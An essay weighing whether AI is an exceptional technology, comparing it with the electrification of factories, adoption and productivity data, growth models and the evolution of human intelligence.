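# Is Artificial Intelligence Different in Kind from Other Technologies?

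## What it would mean for AI to be an exceptional technology

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do tasks people do by thinking, such as translating a letter, writing a program or finding a tumour on a scan. Economists and historians usually judge a new technology by the record of older ones, but people disagree about whether that record is any guide to AI. A technology is exceptional if nobody can judge its course or effects well from that record. A technology can be powerful without being exceptional. Electricity, the standard example of an ordinary technology, changed almost everything people do.

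The best-known defence of the view that AI is an ordinary technology is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call a technology normal if, however powerful, it spreads through society and stays under human control much as electricity or the internet did. Also in April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then accelerates sharply. The two texts have since represented opposite sides of the debate. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, traces the most urgent disputes over AI policy to whether AI is normal.

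### Five claims

People who call AI exceptional tend to run several claims together. At least five are in play:

1. AI spreads through firms, households and institutions faster than earlier technologies did.
2. General intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across many unrelated domains, including new ones, is not an ordinary artefact. (An artefact is an object that someone makes on purpose, to serve a function the makers or users have in mind.)
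3. Limits on energy, materials and data do not hold AI back.
4. The abilities of AI systems do not stop near the human level.
5. AI can speed up its own improvement.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) describes the adoption of generative AI, which produces text and images, as so ordinary that it is boring. That claim is about adoption, and it could remain true even if the software outperformed every living scientist. AI could speed up research on AI and then run short of electricity. It could also spread faster than any earlier invention without ever becoming much more capable than a competent clerk.

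The claim about self-improvement is probably the most important, because the technologies usually compared to AI offer so little like it. Cars changed the world, as Thompson remarks, but they did not transform themselves into fighter jets. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls an AI able to build itself a major development in the history of technology. Anthropic sells AI systems and has an interest in making them seem momentous, but it is hard to deny that such a system would be a major development. People dispute whether it is coming and how large its effects would be.

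### The terms of the dispute

Most of the argument now concerns one kind of AI, the language model. A language model is a very large collection of numbers, together with a program that calculates with them. Before training, the numbers are arbitrary and the output is gibberish. During training, the program predicts the next token in a text, and a procedure then shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After enough repetitions, the adjusted numbers let the program answer questions or write code. A token is a word or part of a word, and is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model. Engineers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. Compute requires chips and electricity, and training also requires text, so the supply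 of any of these could set a material limit.

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. ITIF's think-tank essay *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* counts about half a dozen in modern times, including electricity, telecommunications and digital computing. It describes AI as the latest stage in a ninety-year evolution of the computer. AI could be a general-purpose technology and still be exceptional, if it has some property that none of the others had.

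Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine with general intelligence, but definitions vary. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss one definition, a single system able to perform every economically valuable task. They object that the set of such tasks would keep changing, because once machines do a task cheaply, its value falls and people turn to other tasks, some of which do not exist today.

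Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call the usual conception of it incoherent, partly because intelligence is not a quantity on a single scale. AI Future Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, borrows a joke from a 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues. Size is not a quantity on a single scale either, since height, weight and volume can rank objects differently, yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a man. This seems a fair answer to the worry about scales, but it doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection, that AI should be compared with people who use AI. Whether such people always keep up is an empirical question, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

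The word "unbounded" causes more trouble than any of these, because writers use it in three senses.

Calling AI exceptional can mean that it has no limit. In 1909, the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and wrote that the pace of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Calling AI exceptional can mean that its intelligence has a limit, but one far above the human level. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, expects intelligence to spread out from Earth and rearrange matter and energy until they compute as well as they can, which would be an extremely high limit.

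AI could also be exceptional in the sense that it meets no limit within the period under discussion. The forecaster Theodore Modis has long objected to Kurzweil that growth under competition follows an S-curve, steep in the middle and flat at the end. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about when the curves flatten. For someone planning for 2040, a curve that flattens in 2200 is effectively the same as one that never flattens.

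All three examples come from the history of such predictions in *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025). The distinction matters because the most common reply to the idea of unbounded AI, that the Earth is finite, refutes only the claim that AI has no limit at all. AI could still be exceptional if its limit were well above human ability or were reached late. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they dispute the inference from capability to power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings.

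### The main positions

Narayanan and Kapoor present their thesis as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe current AI as a tool. They predict that, for the foreseeable future, AI will transform the economy over decades and people will remain in charge of it. They argue that governments should therefore treat AI as a tool, build up society's resilience to shocks and avoid drastic measures justified only by a coming superintelligence. A reader may well accept the description but doubt the prediction. The description alone doesn't justify the prescription either, since a government might want precautions against a tool that is likely to turn into something else.

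Five months later, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated their core thesis as a causal claim in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, and that many steps lie between a more capable model and any effect on society, so people can intervene at many points. They call this a very weak claim, almost a tautology to those who share it, and say they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They also say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of the thesis, since they never assumed that capabilities would stop improving.

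This makes the position rather hard to test, but a footnote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* does name one condition under which it is more likely to be wrong. That condition is recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then make further improvements. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to machine-learning researchers in Seoul that July, Narayanan (2026) made the condition part of the thesis itself, saying that the framework is correct and useful unless and until some discontinuity arrives. The guide's main text makes a stronger claim, that even self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because the bottlenecks (the slow or scarce inputs that limit the whole) lie outside the machine, where better technical design cannot remove them.

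The AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years of the group's 2025 reply, and to become so capable that calculations about what AI cannot do no longer apply. The group does not predict a sudden jump, but it argues that continuous growth can still be very steep, and compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. The two camps still disagreed widely when they wrote a joint article for Asterisk in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The *AI 2027* side thought superintelligence and swarms of solar collectors around the Sun were possible within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual, year-on-year economic growth.

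Other critics argue that the idea of exceptional AI serves particular economic and political interests. *The Myth of AI Exceptionalism* makes this argument about talk of radical novelty and inevitable progress, and places AI in a line of aids to thinking that begins with early writing systems. It also makes a sizeable concession, that AI has some distinctive properties of agency. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, makes a related complaint about mythological language, in response to a September 2026 speech at the United Nations. In that speech, President Trump said that whoever wins frontier AI, the most advanced kind, wins, and urged that it be called "super intelligence".

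Interests probably shape how people on both sides talk about AI. ITIF uses the case for continuity to argue against stringent regulation, which suits the companies that would face it. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Neither observation is evidence about whether AI will spread slowly or improve itself.

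The political scientists Fisher and Severini divide the disputants into transformationalists, who expect AGI to remake society, and sceptics. They argue that the two groups disagree more about how to read the history of technology than about any technical fact. Everyone in the debate must take a view on three questions: whether intelligence without biology is possible and recognisable, over what span of time predictions make sense, and whether technological growth will accelerate, hold steady or stagnate. If bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, growth stagnates; if the two keep pace, growth is steady; and if innovations multiply faster, the result is the runaway growth that some writers call the singularity. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that the productivity of research halves about every thirteen years, which counts against simply assuming runaway growth. They add that belief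 in inevitable AGI can help bring it about, since states and companies that believe in it will race to be first.

Much of this seems right, and it explains why people who share the same technical facts end up so far apart. But Fisher and Severini go too far in holding that the answers are beyond scientific proof. People may choose their forecasts for philosophical reasons, but the forecasts can still turn out wrong. Fisher and Severini's own history includes forecasts drawn from the past that have already failed. Adams's deadline of 2025 has passed. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent, but the American figure is now near 92.

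### Which precedents count

These positions reflect a disagreement about method. Forecasters base their first guess about a new case on a set of past cases, called a reference class. Sceptics complain that people can reject any reference class by saying "AI is different". If someone points out that factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, or that earlier automation left plenty of work for people, the reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way round the obstacle. Nobody has built that system, so its defenders can give it whatever property the reply requires, and no fact about existing AI counts against the reply. The AI Futures Project comes close to arguing this way when it says that future models will make its opponents' calculations moot. But it has attached a date to the claim, and ten years without a self-improvement loop would refute it.

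The opposite complaint is that comparing AI to electricity assumes the answer. All the earlier "general-purpose technologies" took decades to transform the economy, so anyone who starts from that class will conclude that AI needs decades as well. A different class would give a different result. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer* holds that human-like machine minds would be another intelligent form of life, something people have not dealt with since the Neanderthals died out. Watters (2026), who also rejects predictions of doom, argues in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* that the comparison also assumes that technology always moves towards progress and that people have no choice but to accept it.

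AI Futures Project cites a March 2020 column by the economist Tyler Cowen, written when the new coronavirus was spreading in China. Cowen distinguished "growthers", who extrapolated the curve of infections, from "base-raters", who trusted that the world seldom changes quickly. The growthers were right that time, but one case shows only that base rates can fail. The group itself mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as a false alarm.

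Narayanan and Kapoor do not always rely on precedent either. They say that catastrophic risk from AI has no useful reference class, so numerical estimates of it lack a foundation. The AI Futures Project replies that estimates for nuclear war are hardly better founded, since skilled forecasters have differed tenfold on the yearly risk of death from it, yet governments still prepare for it.

Older technologies are good evidence for a claim about AI to the extent that they share the causes that matter to that claim. How fast a hospital or a law firm changes its habits depends on managers, training, contracts and regulators, which are much the same whether it is adopting electric motors or chatbots. The history of electricity is therefore good evidence about how quickly organizations will adapt to AI. It is close to no evidence on whether machines can do research on machines, because electrical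 machinery did not do research.

The electrification of factories tests the claim that AI spreads faster than earlier technologies. The divergence of humans from chimpanzees and the language model, considered as a kind of system, both bear on whether general intelligence is an ordinary artefact. Four cases concern material limits: the 1972 computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, an estimate that superintelligence would need too much energy, the data centre Colossus 2, and a forecast that AI developers would run out of human-written text. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting and persuasion tests whether abilities stop near the human level. AI laboratories' use of AI systems in their own AI research tests whether AI can speed up its own improvement.

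## The electrification of factories and the spread of AI through the economy

Most arguments that AI will spread slowly rest on the electrification of American factories between about 1880 and 1930. The economic historian Paul David made that episode a standard precedent. In the 1980s, computers were advancing quickly while measured productivity grew disappointingly slowly. David (1990) explained the gap in *The Dynamo and the Computer* by comparing the computer with the electric generator, or dynamo.

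The incandescent lamp dates from 1879, and Edison's first central power stations followed within a few years. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) repeats David's figures for around 1900, when only 3 per cent of homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares took until about the 1920s to reach half, and electricity had little effect on productivity growth until then. When David published his analogy in 1990, the microprocessor was about as old as the incandescent lamp had been in 1900, so by that analogy it was too early to expect the gains from computers.

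### From shafts to wires

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine usually drove every machine. It turned iron or steel line shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the whole length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. Devine (1983) notes in *From Shafts to Wires* that fire could spread through the holes for belts between floors, that the whole network turned from morning to night however few machines were in use, and that a broken shaft stopped work in the entire room.

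The first owners to electrify took out the steam engine, put in a large motor and kept everything else. In a textile mill, one motor might drive more than a thousand looms through the old shafts. From the 1890s, some owners cut the long shafts into short ones, each with its own motor. Engineers called this group drive. General Electric's works at Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. With group drive, a manager could stop one department without stopping the others, and a typical factory burned 20 to 25 per cent less coal.

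That saving mattered little, because energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of production. Even at the top of that range, cutting the coal bill by a quarter lowered production costs by less than 1 per cent.

The large gain came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. The motors were expensive, since each had to meet its own machine's peak demand. But managers could now arrange machines in the order the work required, run cranes through space that the shafts had blocked, and put up lighter buildings. Manufacturers told engineering meetings around 1901 that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These were their own estimates and probably overrepresent the successes. Still, the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much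 power as the belts.

### Why the gain took forty years

Engineers thus knew about the larger gain some twenty years before most factories achieved it. By Devine's figures, electric motors supplied under 5 per cent of factory drive in 1899 and 25 per cent in 1909. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the share at just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades before 1919, and by more than 5 per cent a year in the following decade. This growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

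David's main explanation for the delay is that the old factories still worked. To get the benefits of a new layout, an owner would have had to write off a sound steam mill, which was rarely profitable. Architects and electrical engineers also had to work out the new designs one industry and one site at a time, and the real price that utilities charged for electricity fell substantially only after 1914.

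Electricity was only partly responsible for the productivity surge of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to reorganise. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites estimates that electrification accounts for between a quarter and half of the decade's productivity growth in manufacturing.

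More recent research has complicated David's story. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compared industries that had always needed a lot of power with industries that needed little, both in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant and in counties farther away. Near the plants, the power-intensive industries were already pulling ahead in output per worker by 1900, and changes in equipment and in the mix of workers followed within ten years. When the researchers ignored location and compared industries alone, the familiar long lag reappeared. They conclude that electricity raised productivity slowly across the nation but very quickly where cheap power was available.

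Damron's records of individual factories in North Carolina only partly fit this. Five per cent of the state's textile producers had electricity in 1905 and 83 per cent had it in 1926, and factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to adopt it. But factories that had already paid for water power switched less readily than those with steam. Corporations switched more readily than partnerships, probably because they could raise the money.

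If factories spent much of the forty years waiting for cheap electricity, AI need not take as long to spread, because most offices already have the internet connection it requires. If they spent the time replacing old plant and learning new layouts, a similar delay is more likely. The evidence suggests that both causes contributed, so anyone who applies the forty-year figure directly to AI is probably overestimating the wait.

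### The four stages, applied to software

Narayanan and Kapoor generalise from electricity to a sequence of four stages. In his Seoul lecture, Narayanan applied it to software engineering:

1. Methods: the models themselves become more capable.
2. Products: companies build coding agents, programs that use a model to write, run and correct code.
3. Early adoption: programmers first tried "vibe coding", in which they let the model write and check little of the result, and later found more disciplined ways of working.
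4. Adaptation: firms and whole industries reorganise around the new tool.

The fourth stage corresponds to the new factory layout. Narayanan expects it to take decades and says that it has hardly begun, even in software. He speculates that if agents learn to write very large programs without serious faults, custom software for each team may make more sense than one product shared by billions of people. Companies that sell software might then lose their purpose.

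He also explains why faster coding has not made programmers redundant. He divides their work into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and answering for the result. AI shortens the execution, but that was only about a third of the work. He adds that unreliability slows automation. An agent that scores 70 per cent on a test may succeed every time on 70 per cent of the tasks, or it may fail unpredictably on any of them. A firm can hand over work to the first agent but hardly to the second. His team found that over roughly two years of model releases, accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

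### What the adoption figures measure

Surveys of firms give the broadest picture of AI's spread. The US Census Bureau asked firms the same question in November 2025 and July 2026, and the share using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent. That growth is steady rather than explosive, but a firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts letters with a chatbot or the whole company depends on AI. McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The State of AI in 2026*, found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year before. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37 per cent.

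A survey cannot show how much more people produce once they use AI. The best recent evidence comes from a single software company, whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for approval. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after first using AI, then subtracts the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. This removes the effect of whatever affected everyone at once, such as the announcement.

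The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. That increase includes the effects of other changes at the company, and the researchers' main estimate for the effect of AI is a factor of 1.46. Pull requests rose by about 12 per cent as soon as developers started using AI, and most of the remaining gain built up over months of use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools. Two stricter methods gave an average gain of only about 14 to 18 per cent, which is not clearly distinguishable from zero, although He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time. The company also paid for unlimited use, so the gains at other firms would probably be smaller.

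AI raised output by 44 per cent in collections of code started since 2022. In older collections the estimated increase was 12 per cent, which could be due to chance. The newer code also used more modern languages and tools, so age may not fully explain the difference, but the pattern resembles the one David described in factories, where serviceable steam mills slowed the switch to electricity.

The other detail is that the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company coped largely by automating review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. This is a difficulty for Narayanan's claim that AI is not compressing the delivery layer, since AI took over part of that layer within months. It is less clear whether AI did the job as well. Developers did not have to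 undo a larger share of changes than before, but that is a coarse test, and a growing share of the human reviews were approvals without comment.

More code does not necessarily mean more useful software. In results reported by MIT Sloan in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads.

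### The objection that chatbots need no refitted factory

The AI Futures Project thinks the comparison with factories misses how people adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite hospitals and courts, which adopt predictive software slowly because errors have serious consequences. The group replies that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads, and that many of them never ask an institution for permission. A hospital might spend years and millions on a system to predict sepsis, while 76 per cent of doctors, according to a study the group cites, had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. In another study, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. The group argues that a chatbot fits into existing work much as a paralegal fits into a law office, because it takes instructions in ordinary language.

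The group adds that the most important adopters in its scenario are governments, armies and, above all, AI laboratories, which face little regulation and already use their own systems in AI research. It concedes that adoption will face more barriers in industry, where firms may have to build robots and refit factories.

That concession has some support. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary study of American manufacturers using Census data for 2017 and 2021. It found that firms deploying industrial AI lost productivity at first and gained only later. As they adjusted, unfinished goods piled up, and the firms bought robots and shed workers.

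Narayanan and Kapoor answered the headline adoption figures before the AI Futures Project raised them, arguing in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that what matters is how much people use AI. In August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, whereas personal computers had reached only 20 per cent in three years. But AI was used for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Chatbots can also be free to try, whereas computers were expensive. Measured by intensity of use, AI may even have spread more slowly than the PC.

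The AI Futures Project objects that hours of use are a poor measure of importance. It points out that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that a government official could take an entire tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. It also expects the hours to rise quickly. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on one coding tool rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer per month. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold over the same months. Intensity of use can therefore grow very fast, as the AI Futures Project expects, but it is not a reliable guide to results.

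The objection seems right about early adoption. A factory owner who only replaced the engine saved perhaps 1 per cent of his costs, while a software company that added AI to its existing teams got about 46 per cent more pull requests in under a year, even if some of that gain was lost before it reached customers. The objection is weaker for adaptation. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan has changed her own habits, but the hospital still schedules, bills and answers for mistakes as before.

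### If labour can be manufactured

Electricity and AI differ more fundamentally in what they replace than in speed. Electricity mostly replaced steam and water power, and the labour it saved was largely in hauling materials round the factory, which took over 20 per cent of the average factory's wage bill. Damron found that electrified factories paid higher average wages, with the largest gains going to the best-paid, although a smaller share of the value of output went to labour. Electrification still left people plenty of work to do, but AI might in time replace human labour in every task, and then the history of electricity would be a poor guide to the effect on growth.

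A standard model of growth explains why. Economists often write output as Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, A is the state of technology, and α is commonly taken as about one third. If a country doubles its capital but not its workers, output rises by only 26 per cent (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). Each further doubling takes twice as much new capital as the last and raises output by the same 26 per cent. Investment alone therefore cannot sustain growth, and in the long run income per person grows only as fast as technology improves.

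If firms could build workers as they build machines, doubling both K and L would double output, and the larger output could be invested in the next doubling. Growth would no longer slow, even without new ideas. But some of the new workers would do research, so A would rise too. If the first doubling took ten years and each doubling improved technology by 10 per cent, the second would take about 9.1 years and the third about 8.3, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 110 years. No economy can produce an infinite amount, but the model may still be a fair guide to the decades before land or energy runs short.

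Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make this argument in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). In their account, for most of history more output meant more food, more food meant more people, and more people had more ideas, which led to more output. This loop broke when richer families stopped having more children, but AI workers could restore it. Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether the economy could then grow about ten times as fast as it does today. They consider nine counterarguments, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and find most of them unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that such growth is plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

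Narayanan answers fears of mass replacement by pointing to professions that AI was expected to eliminate. Employment of radiologists has grown since Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted a decade ago that they would disappear, and the number of translators has held roughly steady. These are good examples of what happens when a machine does part of a job, but they don't bear on the growth model, which concerns a machine that does the whole job.

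### Weak links

Whether growth would take off depends heavily on the tasks that machines cannot yet do. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has long studied this as the problem of "weak links". The idea is that if production needs every task, as a chain needs every link, improving most of them helps only until the remaining ones limit output.

In the simplest case, each unit of output needs a fixed amount of every task. Suppose a product takes ten hours of work and AI takes over nine of them, leaving one that still needs a person. Ten hours of labour that used to yield one product can now yield ten, so output rises at most tenfold, however fast or capable the machines are. It rises that much only if everyone who did the other nine hours of work can move to the remaining work. In general, if AI takes over a share s of working time, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s).

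A tenfold increase over forty years comes to about 6 per cent a year, roughly three times the usual growth rate of a rich country. Fixed proportions are also an extreme assumption, because people buy more of whatever becomes cheaper and make do with less of the rest. The elasticity of substitution measures how much they do this. If it is 0.5, producers use about 0.5 per cent more of one task relative to another when its relative price falls by 1 per cent. The ceiling is then the square of the earlier one, or a hundredfold.

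| Share of working time that becomes free | Ceiling on output, fixed proportions | Ceiling on output, elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | none set by labour | none set by labour |

The first row gives Narayanan's estimate that coding is a third of a programmer's work. If the other two thirds could not shrink, a team could produce at most 1.5 times as much, even if coding took no time. The company that He and colleagues studied roughly doubled its pull requests per developer, and longer hours account for little of the increase. The developers must therefore have spent less time per change on something other than coding, and human review is an obvious candidate. Weak links do limit output, but firms work on them as soon as they cause problems. Firms cannot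 fix some of them, and Narayanan gives the example of clinical trials, which can need thousands of patients and take ten to fifteen years, much of it spent waiting to see what happens to people.

The last two rows of the table show why growth forecasts differ so much. An economist who expects AI to take over 99 per cent of working time and one who expects 100 per cent hold nearly the same opinion about AI, but only the first forecast implies that labour puts a ceiling on output. The last 1 per cent presumably includes physical work, which would require building robots first, and work that people want a person to do. Electricity is no precedent for the step from 99 to 100 per cent, because it never came close to taking over all the necessary work that people did.

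## Humans and chimpanzees: what general intelligence has done before

Electricity is a poor precedent for a machine that could do all the work people do, so some writers look for one in biology. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived some six million years ago. Since then, humans have landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees still fish for termites with sticks. These writers argue that if general intelligence made that difference, it could make a similar one again in a machine.

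### The argument from evolution

The philosopher Nick Bostrom begins *Superintelligence* (2014) with this comparison. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines in detail what the evolution of human brains might show about AI. Neither writer uses numbered premises, but together their argument comes to something like this:

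1. Humans dominate other species because of their brains. Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet their fate depends more on people than on gorillas.
2. The biological change behind this was modest. Human brains are roughly three times as large as those of the great apes, and the difference arose within a few million years, a short time in evolution.
3. Every other technology, from the stone axe to the power station, came from the abilities that those brains gave people.
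4. A machine could have the same abilities, and probably to a higher degree.
5. Such a machine would therefore be a source of technologies and not just one more of them, and people might come to depend on it as gorillas depend on people.

The fourth premise requires some reason to think that intelligence does not stop at the human level. Yudkowsky argues for this from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 per cent of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets an animal do the same thinking with 19 per cent. If further thinking would hardly help the animal, its descendants should end up with smaller brains and use the spare energy for something else, such as fighting disease. But the brains of human ancestors grew, so further thinking must have kept improving their chances of leaving offspring. Similarly, when lamps become more efficient, people may buy so much more light that they spend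 more on it in total.

The fossil record also counts against the idea that every gain in intelligence takes vastly more hardware. Yudkowsky puts the human brain at only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He thinks most of the difference lies in how the brain works, because natural selection can enlarge organs quickly, and humans would probably have appeared much sooner if a bigger ape brain had been enough. The change from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* also did not take ten times as long as the earlier change from the smaller-brained *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

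However, all this evidence stops at the human level. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today, which suggests that selection for larger brains had weakened by then. Difficult childbirth might explain that, but Yudkowsky isn't sure it does, and he concedes that the record provides very little evidence of how much a larger brain increases intelligence. The evidence is also subject to a selection effect. The fact that intelligence evolved here doesn't show that it evolves easily, because there is nobody to notice on planets where it never evolved.

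Thorstad (2022) raises a related objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued from the gap between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person, and Thorstad replies that one observation of high returns to intelligence cannot show that the returns stay high. The same objection applies to the fossil record, although it is better evidence than one man's career because it covers millions of years. The record shows that natural selection, which has no foresight, got from an ape's intelligence to a human's without an enormous increase in brain tissue. That makes a ceiling exactly at the human level seem an odd coincidence, but it doesn't show how far above us the ceiling is.

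### The cultural explanation

Bostrom says that a modest advantage in intelligence became a large one because each generation could build on what earlier ones had achieved. Some anthropologists and psychologists go further and think that this accumulation explains most of human success, and that individual human brains are less impressive than they look.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich illustrates the point in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) with European explorers who died in places where local people lived well. In 1846, ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. None of the 129 men on the expedition survived, although Inuit had lived in the region for generations. In 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills died of hunger and exhaustion in the Australian interior, on land that fed the Yandruwandha people. The explorers were presumably no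 less intelligent than the locals, but they lacked know-how, such as how to hunt seals through the ice or prepare a fern safely, and they couldn't work it out in time.

Testing the idea requires people who have human brains but have not yet absorbed much human culture. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, chose 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. They gave 16 kinds of task to the children, to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and to 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. The physical tasks concerned space, quantity and cause, such as tracking a hidden reward as it moved. The social tasks concerned learning by watching, communicating, and working out what someone else was looking at or trying to do.

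The children should have led by a similar margin in both domains if humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, but mainly on the social tasks if humans have a special capacity for culture.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone else solve it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
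| Using a stick to get a reward out of reach | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The results fit the second prediction much better. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks overall, and they did far worse with the stick. After watching an experimenter solve a simple but unobvious problem, however, the children usually solved it too, while the apes hardly ever did. The hypothesis that Herrmann and colleagues defend implies that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills.

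They also suggest an alternative, that what is special about humans may be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The children beat the apes at inferring where a reward was from a noise or a change of shape. But the children were only two and a half, with much of their development still ahead, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. So equal scores do not show that an adult raised without culture would reason no better than a chimpanzee.

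Social skill can't be enough on its own either. Dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks, as Herrmann and colleagues note, but dogs have no technology. The same goes for communication. In a dialogue by Yudkowsky, one speaker imagines chimpanzees that could pass skills directly from brain to brain, and doubts that they would understand linear algebra even after a million years. This is speculation, but accumulating knowledge plausibly requires both a way to share it and individuals who can understand it.

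The cultural account therefore changes the first premise of the evolutionary argument but does not remove it. Humans dominate other species because their brains let them pool knowledge that none of them could have collected alone. The cultural account arguably strengthens the second premise. Seed and Tomasello (2010) think the mental skills unique to humans very likely evolved only recently, as humans developed a cultural way of life. Herrmann and colleagues doubt that *Homo erectus* had the crucial social skills one to two million years ago. If they are right, a late and fairly small biological change made everything from farming to spacecraft possible.

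### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a different lesson from human history in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate because their knowledge and tools have changed. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore credit technology with human power. In a sense, they say, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with humans who had no technology. AI would then continue a very old process of people becoming more powerful by making better tools.

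This is largely right as history, although the AI Futures Project mentions unsettled evidence that humans continued to evolve higher intelligence during the past 10,000 years. But we can't learn what the brain contributes by comparing modern humans with ancient ones, because their brains are roughly the same. Chimpanzees have had just as long to accumulate tools and have accumulated very few. People today are more powerful than people were 50,000 years ago because of technology, but they have that technology because of their brains. Narayanan and Kapoor's observation is therefore compatible with the third premise, that technology came from human abilities.

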